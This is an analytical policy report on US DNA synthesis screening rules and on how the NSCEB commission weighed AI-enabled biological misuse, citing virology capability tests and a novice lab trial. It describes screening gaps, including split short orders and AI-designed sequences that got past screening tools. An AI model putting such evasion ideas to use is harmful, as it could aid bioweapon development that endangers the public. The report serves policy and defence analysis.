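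A funded researcher who breaks the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for federal funding for up to five years. One person's violation can also count against the whole institution. The government can treat false assurances of compliance as fraud under the False Claims Act. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and will be fully in force in October 2027.

### One order, two buyers

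Suppose a federally funded university laboratory and a privately funded company each order the same piece of DNA, which is 60 nucleotides long and most closely matches a gene from a dangerous virus. The piece is harmless by itself, and is less than 1 percent as long as the poliovirus genome, for example, but someone could join it to other pieces.

| | Federally funded laboratory | Privately funded company |
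|---|---|---|
| 2024 framework, with its original 200-nucleotide window | Must use a supplier that follows the framework, but the order is too short to require a sequence check | May use any supplier, with no federal duty to check the order |
| NSTM-6, in full force | Must use a certified supplier, which sends the order to a verified screener | May use an uncertified supplier, which has no duty to check the order |
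| S. 3741, if enacted | The supplier must verify the customer and follow Commerce's screening rules | The same rules apply |

The framework's screening window was due to shrink to 50 nucleotides in October 2026, which would have caught more short orders if the framework had lasted. Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* warned customers of the change. But the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page from ASPR, part of the health department, shows that agencies had already been ordered to revise or replace the framework.

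NTI mainly criticizes NSTM-6 for leaving out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. In the example, the 60 nucleotides pose the same risk whoever pays for them, but only the university's order must go through a verified screener.

The gap may be smaller in practice, because suppliers with both funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, and the policy encourages them to do so. NTI replies that nothing requires it, and that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. An attacker needs just one supplier willing to fill the order. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), staff at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio set a goal that more than 80 percent of providers should screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want enough secrecy that a bad actor can't easily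 tell which providers are lax. The new policy's public list of certified suppliers works against that second aim, since it also reveals who isn't certified. Funded laboratories need the list to follow the rules, so the obvious remedy is to require every supplier to screen.

S. 3741 would do that, but it might not catch this order. The bill sets no minimum length, so Commerce could choose a threshold above 60 nucleotides, which would make the check weaker than the one the university already has under NSTM-6. To avoid that, the regulations would need to be at least as strict about length as NSTM-6.

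NSTM-6's length threshold is also a weakness. Either buyer could order two 30-nucleotide pieces, and neither would reach it. Esvelt notes that someone could buy many short fragments from different suppliers and join them. The Senate bill's system for detecting split orders is a better answer than lowering the threshold, because laboratories routinely order enormous numbers of very short pieces, and short sequences are more likely to match something dangerous by chance. But the system would work only if suppliers submitted information about fragments that look harmless on their own.

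### Who pays for the checks

Esvelt expects the White House policy to create a lot of work for university biosafety officers. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts whether NIST will get the money to do so much so quickly. NTI notes that the policy makes NIST's work "subject to the availability of funding." A delay at NIST would be a more serious problem than the extra work for biosafety officers, because if NIST verifies screeners late, suppliers can't qualify on time and laboratories could have few places to buy DNA.

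S. 3741 includes some measures to limit the burden of screening on researchers. Suppliers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with good records. Commerce would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks and help suppliers with ambiguous results. These provisions would help established laboratories more than new companies without a record, even though the commission wants startups to flourish.

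Many suppliers want screening to be mandatory despite the cost. In June 2026, leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed an open letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), alongside the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Their support makes commercial sense because a company that screens must compete with others that save money by not screening. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* presents a universal rule as protection for American industry.

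Industry support is still a reason for some caution. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, among the risks for screening policy. Large suppliers that already screen could favor requirements that smaller rivals can't afford. Figures on the cost and delay per order would help Congress judge this risk, and the stress tests that commission staff proposed in 2024 were partly meant to provide them.

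## How did the commission weigh AI misuse against faster innovation?

Synthesis screening applies when someone turns a digital design into physical DNA. AI raises the question of whether anyone should control the models and data that people use at an earlier stage, to produce the design. Commission staff took this up in January 2024 in a series of short papers on "AIxBio," their name for the combination of AI and biotechnology.

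### The risk as staff saw it in 2024

*Risks of AIxBio* (2024), a paper by NSCEB staff, asked policymakers to consider the type of AI tool and the user's intent and laboratory skill. It distinguished large language models, the text-based systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, from biological design tools, which predict or design biological parts such as proteins. It also compared what each offered amateurs and experts.

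| | Amateur | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Collects and summarizes known information, but may leave novices wrongly convinced that they know enough to make a weapon | Helps with troubleshooting and brainstorming; no risk of concern at the time |
| Biological design tool | Probably too difficult to use; no risk of concern at the time | Speeds up research, but could help design more harmful pathogens or ones that evade screening |

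The commission's staff thought most of the danger came from experts who used design tools. They also saw a small chance that a tool trained on incomplete data would lead a well-meaning scientist to design something harmful by accident.

The commission concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon at the time. It reasoned that the models offered only information already on the internet and couldn't provide the hands-on training that dangerous work requires.

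The first reason was weak even in 2024, because public information can be hard to find and understand, and staff themselves listed help with both among the benefits of language models. Their view of experts is also odd, because the paper's table counts brainstorming about "development or dispersal of new pathogens or toxins" as an advantage for an expert but lists no risk of concern. Staff presumably meant an advantage to whoever uses the tool, but some users could be malicious.

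The commission's staff wrote that few empirical studies had quantified the risk, and that nobody had shown whether risky sequences designed by AI would work once someone made them. They urged developers to think about guardrails before language models became more sophisticated. They called a chatbot that would let amateurs operate design tools "still far from a reality," although one company had already announced something similar for its own employees.

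### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

By mid-2025, leading AI developers were less confident than the staff had been. In May, Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company said it had shown that its model could help a novice that much.

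Test results help explain the caution. In April 2025, the nonprofit SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical virology lab problems. Expert virologists answered about 22 percent correctly on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent on the test.

But a written test doesn't measure what someone can do in a laboratory. In February 2026, the research group Active Site published a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted virology-related laboratory tasks. About 5 percent of those with access to language models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those who had only the internet. The group with language models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the differences could have been due to chance. The trial used models from mid-2025, so newer ones might help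 more.

These results suggest that staff underestimated the value of the information language models provide but were more accurate about hands-on skill, at least for novices. The trial doesn't settle the question for experts. Troubleshooting advice is probably more useful to someone who can already carry out the procedures, so the staff's lack of concern about experts using language models now looks like the weakest part of their analysis.

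Their concern about design tools has held up better. In March 2025, a National Academies committee concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that existing tools could help design relatively simple things such as toxins, but not an entirely new virus, partly because the necessary data didn't exist. That September, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported using AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and said some of the genomes worked. In October, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that some AI-designed sequences could get past DNA screening tools, and that software updates reduced the problem.

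### The staff's options and the experts' reply

NSCEB's companion paper, *Policy Options for AIxBio*, lists eleven options, seven under the heading of promoting innovation. The government could collect and standardize biological data, reserve powerful computers for biological research, and set up a national network of cloud laboratories, which are automated and programmed remotely by scientists.

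Two options dealt with oversight. In the first, NIST could establish an independent group to assess the risks of AI models. The group's methods would vary with the model and the danger, and it would work quickly enough not to hold up innovation. In the second, agencies, AI developers and scientific journals could write guidance on publishing code that might be used for harm, and on guardrails for publicly available models.

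Under the last two options, intelligence agencies would assess future risks every year, and a new office would compare American capabilities with those of rivals. Staff wanted this comparison so that the government could "appropriately calibrate AIxBio oversight policies to prevent ceding any competitive advantage."

In April 2024, Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues replied in *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* on behalf of the Federation of American Scientists, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, NTI and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University. They supported most of the options, but wrote that oversight "should not be primarily calibrated as a result of competitive analyses." They said its main purpose should be to protect the public from the worst risks, above all pandemics.

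They asked the commission to concentrate on two kinds of AI capability. One would make it easier to reintroduce viruses with pandemic potential that are extinct or survive only in laboratories and repositories. The other would make it easier to create new or enhanced agents that could start a pandemic. With these in mind, they made several requests:

- Developers of models with significant dual-use risks should have to test them before release, and a federal agency should audit the models.
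- Funders and developers should consider limiting access to the few design tools with especially dangerous capabilities, instead of automatically releasing them to everyone.
- Cloud laboratories should verify their customers and the samples they receive, and keep records of users and experiments.
- The government should control access to new data that could increase pandemic risk, such as data on how viruses spread or evade immunity.
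- Agencies should review potentially harmful algorithms before the work starts, because by the time of publication researchers have already shared the information with collaborators.

Hopkins and colleagues made their mildest request about design tools, asking only for an assessment of ways to manage access. Many of these tools come from university scientists who value open sharing.

The two approaches would often lead to the same policy. They differ when a safeguard is burdensome and a foreign rival does without it. The staff would see that as a reason to consider loosening the safeguard. The experts usually wouldn't, since a pandemic that began with the misuse of an American model would harm Americans whether or not their country led the field. Staff could answer that a safeguard achieves little if a dangerous user can switch to a foreign model. That is a serious objection to restricting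 a model when anyone can download an equivalent, but a weaker objection to checks at cloud laboratories, because their customers need a physical service.

### What the commissioners adopted

In NSCEB's final report, the commissioners mostly present AI-assisted biological harm as something an adversary might inflict. They write that the best deterrent is to "master biotechnology" so that the country can prevent, detect and respond to an attack. Mastering biotechnology could help with vaccines and detection, but it would do little to stop someone from misusing an American tool. The commissioners call the potential for misuse by non-state actors "deeply concerning," but conclude that the country needs defensive technologies.

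None of the 49 recommendations would require testing of AI models. The closest is recommendation 4.4A, which proposes a body that would look for vulnerabilities and test "advanced tools" in the laboratory. Those tools could include AI models, but the commissioners don't say so, and they don't mention any power to delay a release. They mention the federal AI Safety Institute only as an example of slow government, because the government took a year to create it after ChatGPT appeared. Their chart of existing oversight includes the 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, almost three months before the report came out.

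The commission also gives design tools little attention. The commissioners cite AI-powered protein design as a reason to modernize policies that rely on controlling access to pathogens. But 4.4A leaves out managed access to the tools, early review of harmful algorithms, and the staff's guidance on publishing code. The research goals listed in the NSCEB appendices include encouraging the "safe integration" of AI tools into biology, but the explanation that follows is about speeding up research.

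Recommendation 4.1D would have the National Science Foundation spend $80 million to coordinate existing cloud laboratories and help build at least five new ones. It begins with a planning phase, which would be a natural time to write security rules, but it doesn't call for checks on customers or samples. Hopkins and colleagues wanted such rules in place before the network opened, or at least at the same time. They warned that cloud laboratories reduce the skill needed to run experiments, which matters more now that hands-on skill seems to be one of the main remaining barriers for novices.

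The commissioners came closer to the experts on international cooperation. Staff had suggested a working group within an alliance such as the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States and four other English-speaking countries. Hopkins and colleagues wanted a wider forum because a pandemic would spread beyond allied countries. The final report's principle of working with China "where prudent" on safety standards fits that view better than the staff's proposal did. The commissioners also adopted the experts' request for enforcement of synthesis screening.

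NTI, one of the four organizations, has since backed the commission's plan for a new body. *Risky Business* supports the commission's "approach to innovative governance," and in its September 2025 recommendations NTI cites the convergence of synthetic biology and AI as a reason to create the body. That support makes sense even though the commissioners left out several of the 2024 requests, because a capable agency could take them up later.

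### The Web of Biological Data

The commission's most important AI proposal concerns data. Biological design tools need large, consistent datasets, but federal data sit in separate databases with different formats. Recommendation 4.1A would have the Department of Energy create a Web of Biological Data, a single point of entry to these databases. The Web would start with federally funded data and could later add other sources. Under 4.1B, NIST would define standards for "AI-ready" data, and recipients of federal funding who produce large datasets would have to follow them.

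The commission proposed building cybersecurity and access controls into the system from the start and making them "proportionate to the sensitivity of the data." Officials would decide many of the details case by case, guided by some basic distinctions between types of data.

Those distinctions mostly serve purposes other than preventing pandemics. The commissioners say human health data need strict controls, largely to protect privacy. They note that most data on animals, plants and microbes are already openly available. Their examples of sensitive non-human data are manufacturing conditions and farm yields, which companies may want to keep secret. Recommendation 4.2A aims to keep sensitive biological data from China, but it defines "sensitive" by whether the data could identify people.

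A dataset on how changes to an animal virus affect its ability to spread would contain no personal information and might have no commercial value, so neither privacy nor trade secrecy would be a reason to restrict it. Yet this is the kind of data that worried Hopkins and colleagues most. The commissioners' best answer is their statement that "functional" data, which describe what a biological system does, deserve special consideration. An official could use that statement to restrict the dataset, but nothing in the recommendation requires it.

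The standards in 4.1B could make this harder, because they would require AI-ready data to be accessible through a software interface within a year of collection. An interface can have access controls, and agencies could authorize exemptions, but someone would first have to recognize that a dataset was dangerous. Adding a category for data that increase pandemic risk would be simple. The developers of the model behind the 2025 virus designs set a precedent for such restrictions by leaving viruses that infect humans, animals or plants out of its training data.

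On June 11, 2026, members of both parties introduced the Web of Biological Data Act (H.R. 9307 and S. 4770). Its Senate sponsors include commissioners Todd Young and Alex Padilla. The summary in the July NSCEB newsletter says the system would let researchers spend less time preparing data and more time training models, and would help the country outcompete China. It doesn't mention misuse, but a summary this short could easily leave out any access rules in the bill. Congress should still make sure the bill's rules cover dangerous data on pathogens as well as private and commercially valuable data.

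### Do safety and innovation support each other?

The commissioners write that innovation "need not come at the cost of safety, security, and responsibility." They mainly argue that sudden pauses harm both innovation and safety. They say biotechnology has not yet had its equivalent of ChatGPT's release, so the government still has time to prepare. If it waits to react until after a breakthrough, companies may face unexpected halts while China moves ahead.

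This is a good reason to avoid improvised moratoria, but it doesn't count against the experts' proposals. Hopkins and colleagues wanted rules that developers would know in advance and that targeted a small set of severe risks, rather than a pause. They said these rules would "permit the vast majority of AI biotechnology work to move ahead unobstructed." By the commissioners' reasoning, such rules should be better for innovation than waiting for a dangerous model to cause a crisis.

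The experts' claim also needs some qualification, because a developer often can't know whether a model has a dangerous capability without testing it, so a narrow restriction could still require fairly wide testing. Hopkins and colleagues tried to limit this burden by proposing quick assessments for most tools and more rigorous ones for those that could make pandemic pathogens easier to create, but they didn't estimate the cost or delay. The cost might be minor for a large AI company, but a university laboratory that releases a design tool for free may have nobody to do the testing.

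A rule is most likely to help both safety and innovation when it replaces confusion. Synthesis screening is the clearest example, and many suppliers want it to be mandatory. Shared safety tests could have a similar benefit, because developers would no longer each have to invent their own.

Other safeguards would slow some good research because they withhold useful data or tools. Data on how viruses evade immunity can help vaccine designers as well as attackers, and scientists can check and improve design tools that are openly available. Restricting them may still be worthwhile when the possible harm is a pandemic, but the commissioners avoid this choice by describing safety mainly as a way to help innovators. The experts addressed it more directly by asking the government to define what level of risk would be unacceptable compared with the benefits.

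### Money and legislation as signs of priority

The commission's budget suggests that it took safety seriously. The $1.04 billion for recommendation 4.4A is the fourth-largest request in its funding table. The four recommendations on biological data, including the cloud laboratories, would together receive almost twice as much, about $2.03 billion.

These figures are a rough guide at best. The commissioners don't say how much of the money for 4.4A would go to AI risks, and their figures aren't always consistent. One appendix lists $640 million for NIST's work on data standards, while another lists $890 million for the same recommendation. Cost is also a poor measure of importance, because rules can cost the government little. Six of the commission's 18 top-priority recommendations are listed at no cost, including a ban on certain Chinese suppliers. A requirement for companies to test their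 own models might also cost the government little, so the budget's size doesn't explain its absence.

The commission's tally covers more than the 26 enacted provisions. Its July newsletter reports that, by June 1, 2026, 36 recommendations had seen bipartisan action in at least one chamber of Congress, and the White House had included nine in executive actions. The newsletter gives only totals, so it doesn't show how far 4.4A has advanced. 4.4A is probably among the 36, since the commission has endorsed the bipartisan Senate bill on synthesis screening. But that bill has not become law, and Congress has not created the proposed body.

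Even a full breakdown would not show how much Congress cares about safety. The tally of enacted provisions counts one that partly reflects a recommendation the same as one that fully carries it out. Small defense programs can pass as part of the annual defense bill, while 4.4A would take powers away from existing departments, which would be slow and contentious even with strong support. The tally also leaves out executive action, which the government used to make its main changes to dual-use research and synthesis screening in 2026.
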